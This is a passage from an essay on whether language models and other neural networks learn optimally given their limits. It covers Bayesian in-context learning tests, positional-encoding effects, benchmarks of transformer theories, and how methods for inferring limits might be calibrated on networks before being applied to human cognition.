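Falck and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a network only approximates Bayes' rule. Such a network will sometimes make errors, and with a 1% chance of an error at each flip, 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain at least one. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations, discarded outliers and worked out how large a deviation would be harmless. The failures are strong evidence that these models do not learn from independent data by Bayes' rule, even approximately, in all of these settings.

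The failures are weaker evidence about whether the models are optimal for their training loss. Developers trained them on text, where order nearly always matters, and a list of coin flips on a web page may be invented or incomplete. A network that had learned this could predict text extremely well and still fail the test. This defence changes the assumed environment, and it implies that training on real coin flips should remove the violations. When Falck and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-3 further on 10,000 sequences of flips, it came closer to the martingale property but still did not always pass. This result is consistent with the defence, but also with a network that was too small or not trained for long enough.

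Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same violation in a more ordinary task. They had Llama 3.1 answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single response. The average probabilities of the answers drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the response with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The early drift is still a violation, because a Bayesian learner's average probabilities would be steady from the first answer.

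### From exact agreement to a small loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian learners and propose a weaker claim. Training rewards a network for predicting the sequence in front of it, and never for giving the same answer if the examples had come in another order. They therefore measure how much worse the network's predictions are than the Bayesian ones:

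excess loss = Σ b(z) · log₂[b(z) / q(z)]

Here b(z) is the Bayesian probability of outcome z, q(z) is the network's, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 60% and the network's is 65%, the excess is about 0.008 bits.

Dependence on order adds to this loss. Suppose the network predicts 70% when it is given the flips in one order and 50% when it is given the same flips in another, and the Bayesian answer is 60%. The average of the two predictions is correct, but a network given only one order loses about 0.03 bits. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss for a single order equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative term for order.

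They measured the excess in two Qwen2.5 models, mixing 1% of an even guess into each prediction to avoid extreme losses. After 256 coin flips, the excess was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion.

Whether this is close depends on the comparison. The predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. But an ideal learner that has seen n flips loses only about 0.72/n bits on the next one because it doesn't know the coin's bias, or less than 0.003 bits after 256 flips. By that standard, the smaller model predicted about as well as an ideal learner that had seen 30 flips, and the larger one about as well as a learner that had seen 50. Most of the shortfall arose because the models' predictions depended on the order of the flips. When Chlon and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over different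 orders, the gap fell to about 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger, by a slightly different measure.

### Tracing the violations to positional encoding

Attention treats its input as unordered unless something marks each token's position, which most transformers do with a positional encoding. Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on coin flips with four common encodings and with none. The variance of the prediction across orders was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ without an encoding, which is rounding error, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with an encoding. They conclude that the violations come from the encoding and not from the transformer architecture.

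This experiment is less informative than it looks, because the network without an encoding combined its tokens in a way that ignores order, so no other result was possible. In most language models, by contrast, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which gives the model some information about order even without an encoding.

The sizes of the variances also suggest another cause. A variance of 10⁻⁶ is a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, Chlon and colleagues measured about 0.005, or 7 points. The small networks had positional encodings too, but they learned to ignore order almost completely when trained only on coin flips. Positional encodings make dependence on order possible, but training on ordinary text probably explains why that dependence is so large in a language model.

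A better experiment changed the position numbers inside the trained Qwen2.5 model without changing its weights or the tokens. Restarting the numbering for each example cut the variance across orders by a factor of 21. In a control task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. Both results could have turned out otherwise. In the task where order was irrelevant, the loss also rose by 0.03 bits, even though the model depended much less on order. The unfamiliar numbering may itself have raised the loss somewhat, but the result supports the argument that a model can become more consistent across orders without predicting better.

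### Comparison with non-Bayesian predictors

Chlon and colleagues also asked whether a simpler rule would match the models equally well. One such rule predicts the frequency observed so far, so after three heads in three flips, it gives heads a probability of 100%. Their Bayesian reference adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, giving 3.5/4, or 87.5%. After four flips, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over orders, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the simpler rule. This advantage shrank to 0.007 bits after 16 flips and had practically disappeared after 256. The headline figures of 0.020 and 0.011 bits therefore cannot distinguish Bayesian prediction from simple counting.

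Another rule, Laplace's, adds one head and one tail to the counts. It matched the smaller model almost as well as the reference did after four flips, and equally well after 64. But a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would use the same rule. In the coin task, "Bayesian prediction" and "counting with a small correction" can describe the same formula, so predictions alone cannot show which description is right.

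Linear regression is more useful here because a rule that only fits the best line is equally confident about every new input, while a Bayesian learner is less confident where the examples give little information. With four examples, the smaller model's predictions were 0.65 bits closer to the Bayesian learner's than to the fitted line's. They were still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian learner's, so the evidence favours Bayes over this rival but doesn't show close agreement.

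### Whether the revised claim forbids anything new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such revisions. A revision is progressive if the new version of the theory makes predictions that the old one did not, and at least some of them are correct. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the old version's failures. The proposal of an unseen planet beyond Uranus was progressive because it predicted where astronomers could find the planet.

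The claim that a network is close to Bayesian in log loss cannot be falsified until someone specifies how close. Chlon and colleagues set no limit in advance, so if they had measured an excess of 0.2 bits instead of 0.020, they could have attributed it to the network's dependence on order. A stated limit would also constrain other measurements. For example, they prove that with an excess of 0.020 bits, the typical difference between predictions for two random orders is at most about 17 percentage points. But this bound follows mathematically from the excess, so measuring the difference cannot provide a separate test.

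The experiment with position numbers tested a new prediction about the cause of the violations, and the prediction held. But someone could have made the same prediction without the Bayesian account, just by knowing what positional encodings are for. The revision therefore does more to explain the failure than to support the claim that the networks are close to an optimum.

A forecast for other models could change this. The excess fell by nearly half between the two model sizes, both for coins and for a four-sided die. If the same ratio held at 28 billion weights, the excess for coins would be about 0.006 bits. The theory doesn't imply that ratio, but deriving how the excess should depend on the network's size would be a real addition to the account.

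Other researchers claim only that in-context learning is Bayesian under certain assumptions. Falck and colleagues describe a 2021 proof by Xie and colleagues that a model trained perfectly on data from a certain kind of random process must use Bayesian inference to infer the hidden topic of its prompt. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the assumptions under which each attention weight is the probability that its token is the source of the wanted information. Under those assumptions, the weighted average that attention computes is the Bayesian estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Predicting the next token well also requires that the average preserve the relevant information and that the final stage of the network use it correctly.

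A violation in a trained network shows that the network fails to meet at least one of such a theorem's assumptions, so it cannot refute the theorem. But the theorem explains a network's behaviour only if someone shows that the network meets every assumption. Feder and Urbanke could come close to showing this because they chose the source of their training data, but nobody can do so for a model trained on internet text.

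### Seven theories of what transformers find hard

A correct prediction of failure can also mislead if the network fails for a different reason. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Each theory replaces the transformer with a simpler model and classifies tasks as easy or hard for it. The tasks included finding the majority in a string of bits, looking up a symbol by its position, matching brackets, adding binary numbers and finding paths through a network of links. Where a theory's classification of a task was missing, the researchers worked it out themselves.

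The main experiment used four-layer transformers of width 256, trained on inputs of size 8 to 256 with up to 65,536 examples and five random seeds. A task counted as easy if at least one network scored 90% or more on fresh examples of the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The table separates each theory's correct predictions by type.

| Theory | Main idea | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
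|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head selects a single token | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth that cannot count | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth that can count | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange limited messages | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
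| Sensitivity | Functions that change with any single bit are hard to learn | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

In total, 34 of 40 predictions of difficulty held, compared with 47 of 83 predictions of ease. Altabaa and colleagues explain that a prediction of ease is often based on hand-constructed weights that training may never find. Some theories also give only an upper limit on what transformers can do, and a task below that limit may still be too hard.

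Part of the difference has a simpler cause. Eleven of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so calling every task hard would have been right 58% of the time. The fixed training budget also favoured predictions of difficulty. Performance on one of the lookup tasks was still improving with more data when the budget ran out.

Some predictions that a task would be hard failed. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all classify the majority task as hard, because a head that can select only a few tokens cannot count. The trained networks solved it, and in a second experiment they succeeded on inputs eight times longer than any in training. This contradicts no theorem, since the theories concern inputs of unlimited length, but it shows that they are a poor guide to networks working on inputs of this size.

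C-RASP had the best overall record but wrongly classified as hard a simple retrieval task, which is to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report what came after it. C-RASP allows attention to average over earlier tokens but not to select them by content. Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks without this ability by making them attend equally to all available tokens, and these networks did much worse on many tasks. This supports the explanation that C-RASP misclassified the retrieval task because it lacks selection by content.

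### The wrong explanation for a correct prediction

The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP bounds all imply that transformers cannot do this for inputs of every length, and the trained networks failed. An analyst could easily have counted this failure as evidence for an explanation based on the architecture's limits.

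The networks also failed on their own training examples. When trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, they got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of those examples right, depending on the seed. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each one came up about 2,000 times during training.

A network can fail on its training data because it is too small or because training did not find suitable weights. These networks had about three million weights, and a complete list of the answers takes only 256 bits, which suggests that size was not the problem. Altabaa and colleagues also cite constructions of related attention models that can compute parity, and they conclude that the main obstacle is finding suitable weights.

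Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory offers a reason. Flipping any bit of the input changes the parity, so a network that takes only seven of the eight bits into account does no better than guessing. They argue that for functions like this, good weights occupy small, isolated regions where slight changes to the weights ruin performance, so training by small corrections is unlikely to find them. Three theories therefore predicted the right outcome for a reason that does not explain the failure on short strings.

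Another bracket-matching experiment shows more directly that training can fall short. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding, training each on short inputs. For one task with unlimited nesting, only one combination worked on inputs up to size 256, and only with one of its five random seeds. The other four networks had the same architecture as the successful one, so architecture cannot explain their failure.

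Results from large language models give another reason not to blame a failure on too few layers or too little width. Altabaa and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5, and none could reliably find the majority in strings of 128 bits without written reasoning. Four-layer networks trained for this task could do it with far fewer resources, though newer language models may do better than those five.

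### Checks before blaming a resource

These cases suggest that before attributing an error to a limited resource, an analyst should at least check whether the same architecture has better weights. If it does, the network has not reached its constrained optimum, and the limit cannot be the whole explanation. One seed that reaches better weights is enough to show this. An analyst can also build the weights by hand or, for a small task, compare the network's capacity with the size of a complete list of answers. Failing to find better weights is much weaker evidence that none exist, which only a proof like Mahankali and colleagues' can establish.

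The next check is to add the suspected resource, change nothing else and retrain. Altabaa and colleagues changed two things at once in their work on graphs. Their networks could not learn to determine whether a list of links contained a particular one. When the training data also included labels showing whether each link matched, networks of the same design solved the task at every size except 128, where the best one reached 87%. This suggests that the original failure was one of learning. But the researchers had also moved the question from after the list to before it, which lets the network compare each link with the question as it processes the list. Adding the labels without moving the question would separate the two explanations.

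Even in a clean comparison, a third layer may remove an error either because two layers were too few or because the third made good weights easier to find. In the second case, a better training procedure would also fix the two-layer network. The analyst therefore needs to try both adding a layer and improving the training, and the training check matters most when adding a layer appears to work.

Finally, the error should change by the predicted amount. Almost any account implies that more resources help, so an improvement alone is weak evidence. Bordelon and colleagues' formula specifies how much a second layer of linear attention should reduce the error, so a much smaller reduction would count against their account. Piotrowski and colleagues' prediction about attention heads passed a similar check, because a second head was needed only beyond the threshold they had calculated. Wurgaft and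 colleagues' account did not predict the effect of width, so it could not be checked this way.

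## Whether tests on networks bear on explanations of human minds

Critics raised the just-so-story objection against explanations of people, so a successful test on a neural network answers it only if some of what the test shows also applies to people. Tests on networks provide direct evidence that experiments can refute constrained-optimality accounts, and they could provide evidence about whether analysts can recover a system's real limits from its behaviour. That people make the best use of their own limits is a much bolder claim, and it remains open however well the accounts of networks do.

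### Testable accounts of networks and people

Mahankali and colleagues' work on linear attention shows that constrained-optimality explanations can be tested in principle, because a well-trained layer that followed some other rule would have contradicted theirs. But their derivation required exact knowledge of the loss, the data and the architecture, and no psychologist has equivalent knowledge about a person.

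The economists' tests of attention require the analyst to know the rewards but not the limits, so the same tests work on people and networks. Caplin, Martin and colleagues made the rewards known by using experiments in which people earned chances of winning a fixed sum. Anyone who follows standard expected-utility theory and would rather win than not values a 40% chance eight times as much as a 5% chance. The assumption of a fixed limit on attention failed in the task with red and blue balls, when people counted balls, and when they judged which shape appeared most often, at all four levels of difficulty. It also failed when people counted correct equations, but not by a statistically significant margin. Accuracy on that task was already above 80% when rewards were very low, which left little room for improvement.

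The assumption of a fixed limit also failed for the X-ray classifiers that Caplin, Martin and Marx trained, but in a different way. People did better when a correct answer earned more, whereas the networks did best after training with the lowest weight on pneumonia. So although the same test applied to both, the network result would have been a poor guide to how people respond to rewards.

### Checking inferred limits against a specification

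Neuroscientists can check whether a method finds the truth by trying it on a system that is already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduced the state of all 3,510 of its transistors. The behaviour they studied was the chip running three video games.

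Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter for that game, but a researcher might have mistaken one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". A few transistors also switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect its accumulator, which collects results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

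Researchers could test resource-rational methods in the same way. They would train networks with different limits and hide the specifications from an analyst, who would know the task but see only the networks' answers. The analyst would assume that each network did as well as its limits allowed, use its answers to estimate those limits, and commit to the estimate before seeing the specification. Comparing the estimate with the specification would check the method, much as weighing a known mass checks a scale.

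In the urn task, after three reds in a row, the best answer is 68% for a network whose context window holds one ball, 76% for two balls and 79% for three. An analyst could infer the size of the window from the network's answers, provided the network had trained well.

The test should also include networks that behave as if they had a limit they don't have. If the experimenter often switches urns in the middle of a sequence, even a network with a long window should rely mainly on the latest balls, because older ones may have come from a different urn. An analyst who infers a short window from this behavior has mistaken an adaptation to the environment for a shortage of memory. Stopping the training early would also make a network seem to have a limit it doesn't have. And because a network may use less than its specification allows, the experimenter should also change one resource at a time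 and check whether only the analyst's estimate of that resource changes.

No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* comes close in its procedure. It relates the size of 93 open-weight models to the share of obscure factual questions they answer correctly, then leaves out each model in turn and estimates its size from the others. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights, was estimated to have about 18 billion, possibly because it declines to answer many questions. Behaviour can therefore be used to estimate a resource roughly, but this method assumes nothing about optimality, and it needs dozens of systems of known size, which nobody has for brains.

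*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) infers a simulated agent's goals and its beliefs about how its task works, assuming that the agent takes the best action given those beliefs. The method recovered the true values for an agent that fits this assumption. This shows that the calculations work, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent falls short of its optimum. The method also doesn't infer limits on memory or computation.

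Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred limits on people's computation from chess moves, routes and descriptions. They modelled people as running a step-by-step calculation until a budget ran out. The estimated budgets correlated with measures of skill and difficulty, which is encouraging, but stronger chess players may also know more or use a better method. Running the same analysis on a chess program with a preset number of search steps would show whether the analysis can distinguish a larger budget from better knowledge.

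Caplin, Martin and Marx started with a real network and a known loss. Their results imply that some of the X-ray classifiers learned something more costly than others did, but they left open whether this inferred cost corresponds to any resource the computer used. They suggested checking whether some loss functions lead to more passes through the training data. If the inferred costs had no relation to anything in the training logs, that would be a reason to be wary of inferring similar costs from human choices.

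### A memory limit that was partly a misunderstanding

A case from psychology shows how a calibration test could go wrong. In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n places earlier. Performance drops sharply as n grows, and psychologists use the drop to measure working memory. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave the task to GPT-3.5, saw a similar drop, and concluded that the model had a capacity limit of about three, much like a person's.

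Nothing in a transformer's specification suggests such a limit, since all the letters stay in its input. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, therefore looked at which wrong letters models retrieved. The weakest models they tested compared each letter with the one before it, even when the instructions and a worked example specified the letter two places back. Even after ten short practice rounds with corrections, one of these models could not give two correct answers in a row. A person who did this would have misunderstood the task. A mid-level model, Gemma 2 27B, began correctly but switched about halfway through to the easier task of comparing each letter with the previous one. It switched more readily when Hu and Lewis planted answers to the easier task in its earlier responses.

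The strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved the right letter 57% of the time at ten places back. Its accuracy rose to 72% when its input began with worked examples of every easier version of the task. Better examples would not increase a fixed memory capacity. Hu and Lewis conclude that the poor scores are due at least partly to failures to understand the task or keep to it, so a real capacity limit may also contribute. Gong and colleagues did not use a resource-rational method, but an analyst using one could have made the same mistake by assuming that the model's goal was the intended task.

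### Differences between networks and brains

Even if constrained-optimality explanations passed every test on networks, they could still fail for people. Brain activity uses energy, so unnecessary steps are a disadvantage, whereas a standard transformer isn't penalised for using a layer it doesn't need. Neurons are noisy, while a network with fixed weights can give exactly the same output every time for the same input. Evolution shaped brains in environments that no longer exist, and it favoured reproduction rather than accuracy in an experimenter's task. Researchers also can't check their estimates of a brain's limits against known values, as they can with a network.

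Jonas and Kording faced the same objection, that a brain is not a processor. They agree that generalising requires care, but point out that many of the differences make the microprocessor they studied easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, no randomness, and parts that a researcher can disable at will. There is therefore little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on the chip.

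This reply works for resource-rational methods with one exception. A method for estimating how heavily a system penalizes computation might fail on an ordinary network because the network has no such penalty. Experimenters could instead train a network with a penalty of known size on the length of its written reasoning, add random noise to its internal values, and ask an analyst to recover the penalty. Failure would then be a serious problem for the method, but success would carry less weight, because a brain may have penalties that nobody thought to include.

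### Similar behaviour from different causes

Jeffrey Bowers, who wrote the just-so-story critique with Davis, later raised a related doubt about neural networks. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) challenges the common description of deep networks as the best models of biological vision. Bowers and colleagues explain that deep networks have this reputation mainly because they are better than other models at classifying photographs, predicting people's errors and predicting brain signals. But a network can be about as accurate as people while using a very different strategy. For example, a network that recognises cats by the texture of their fur could label most photographs correctly and still fail on an outline drawing.

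In their reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) accept that current networks fail many psychological tests, such as judging similarity and using an object's overall shape, but answer that such failures often don't last. Earlier networks relied on texture, for example, and some newer ones rely on shape about as much as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, instead see the mismatch between networks' and people's strategies growing as networks become larger and more accurate. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues say that nearly everyone expects networks to play an important role in modelling vision, and that the disagreement is partly about how to judge whether networks resemble people.

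A calibration test doesn't require networks to resemble people, because it uses them only as systems with known limits. The dispute over resemblance matters to anyone who argues that people must be close to their optimum because a network that behaves like them is close to its own.

Researchers are having a similar argument about language models that write out their reasoning. De Varda and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on problems that take people longer, with a correlation that averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across seven tasks. This could suggest that people and models ration effort in similar ways. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that the problems place similar demands on people and models, not that both solve them by similar steps.

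Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, changed the effort setting of two OpenAI models and found that the match with human response times stayed almost the same. They take this as a sign that the match is a stable result of training. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, particularly in arithmetic, and Hu and Wang say that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the length didn't change. Their statistical comparisons were also inconclusive.

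They found more detailed similarities in arithmetic. In 47 of 48 comparisons, models wrote more for the harder kind of problem, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Almost any step-by-step method would need more steps for harder problems, so this is weak evidence of a shared way of rationing effort. But training does affect how well models match human times. In earlier work that Hu and Wang describe, models trained to imitate the written reasoning of others had an average correlation with human times of only 0.34, compared with 0.64.

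### The case for using the same methods

Ku and colleagues argue that cognitive science suits the study of language models because outsiders have to learn what they can about closed models from behaviour, as psychologists have long done with people. Ku and colleagues also treat departures from an ideal solution as clues to the underlying process, much as Fleig-Goldstein does for people.

One of their examples gives a good reason to expect some results to carry over. People who briefly see several coloured shapes, including a red square and a blue circle, may remember seeing a red circle. A common explanation is that the mind processes the objects at the same time and represents their colours and shapes separately, so it can assign a feature to the wrong object. Vision-language models make similar errors, and make them more often when the objects in a picture share more features. They also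 get worse at finding an object defined by two features as the number of other objects grows, but easily find one that stands out.

If the limit comes from processing shared features in parallel, any system that processes them this way should have it, whether the system is a brain or an artificial network. Researchers can test this explanation more thoroughly in a network than in people, for instance by showing the network one object at a time or by changing how it represents colours. If the explanation passes, the tests would support the general principle, but psychologists would still need separate evidence that people process the objects this way.

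### Whether people are optimal

Researchers can also use networks to test a specific explanation of human behaviour, by giving a network human limits and training it to do as well as it can. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) reports an experiment in which recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, learned the same task as human participants under different combinations of limits. Without limits, the networks adopted an optimal strategy quite unlike what people did. A limit on processing several things at once moved them towards making decisions in stages, and a limit on working memory changed how much they reconsidered earlier decisions. The network with all the limits came closest to people's responses.

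A match between people and a network with human limits is better evidence than a match with a network that lacks them, because it indicates that people do roughly what training finds under the same restrictions. But the researchers inferred those limits from human behaviour. If people remember less than they could because they use their memory badly, the researchers may underestimate their memory capacity, and a network trained with that smaller capacity will make the inefficient behaviour look optimal. A calibration test could show how often this happens by including networks that have plenty of memory but learned to use it poorly.
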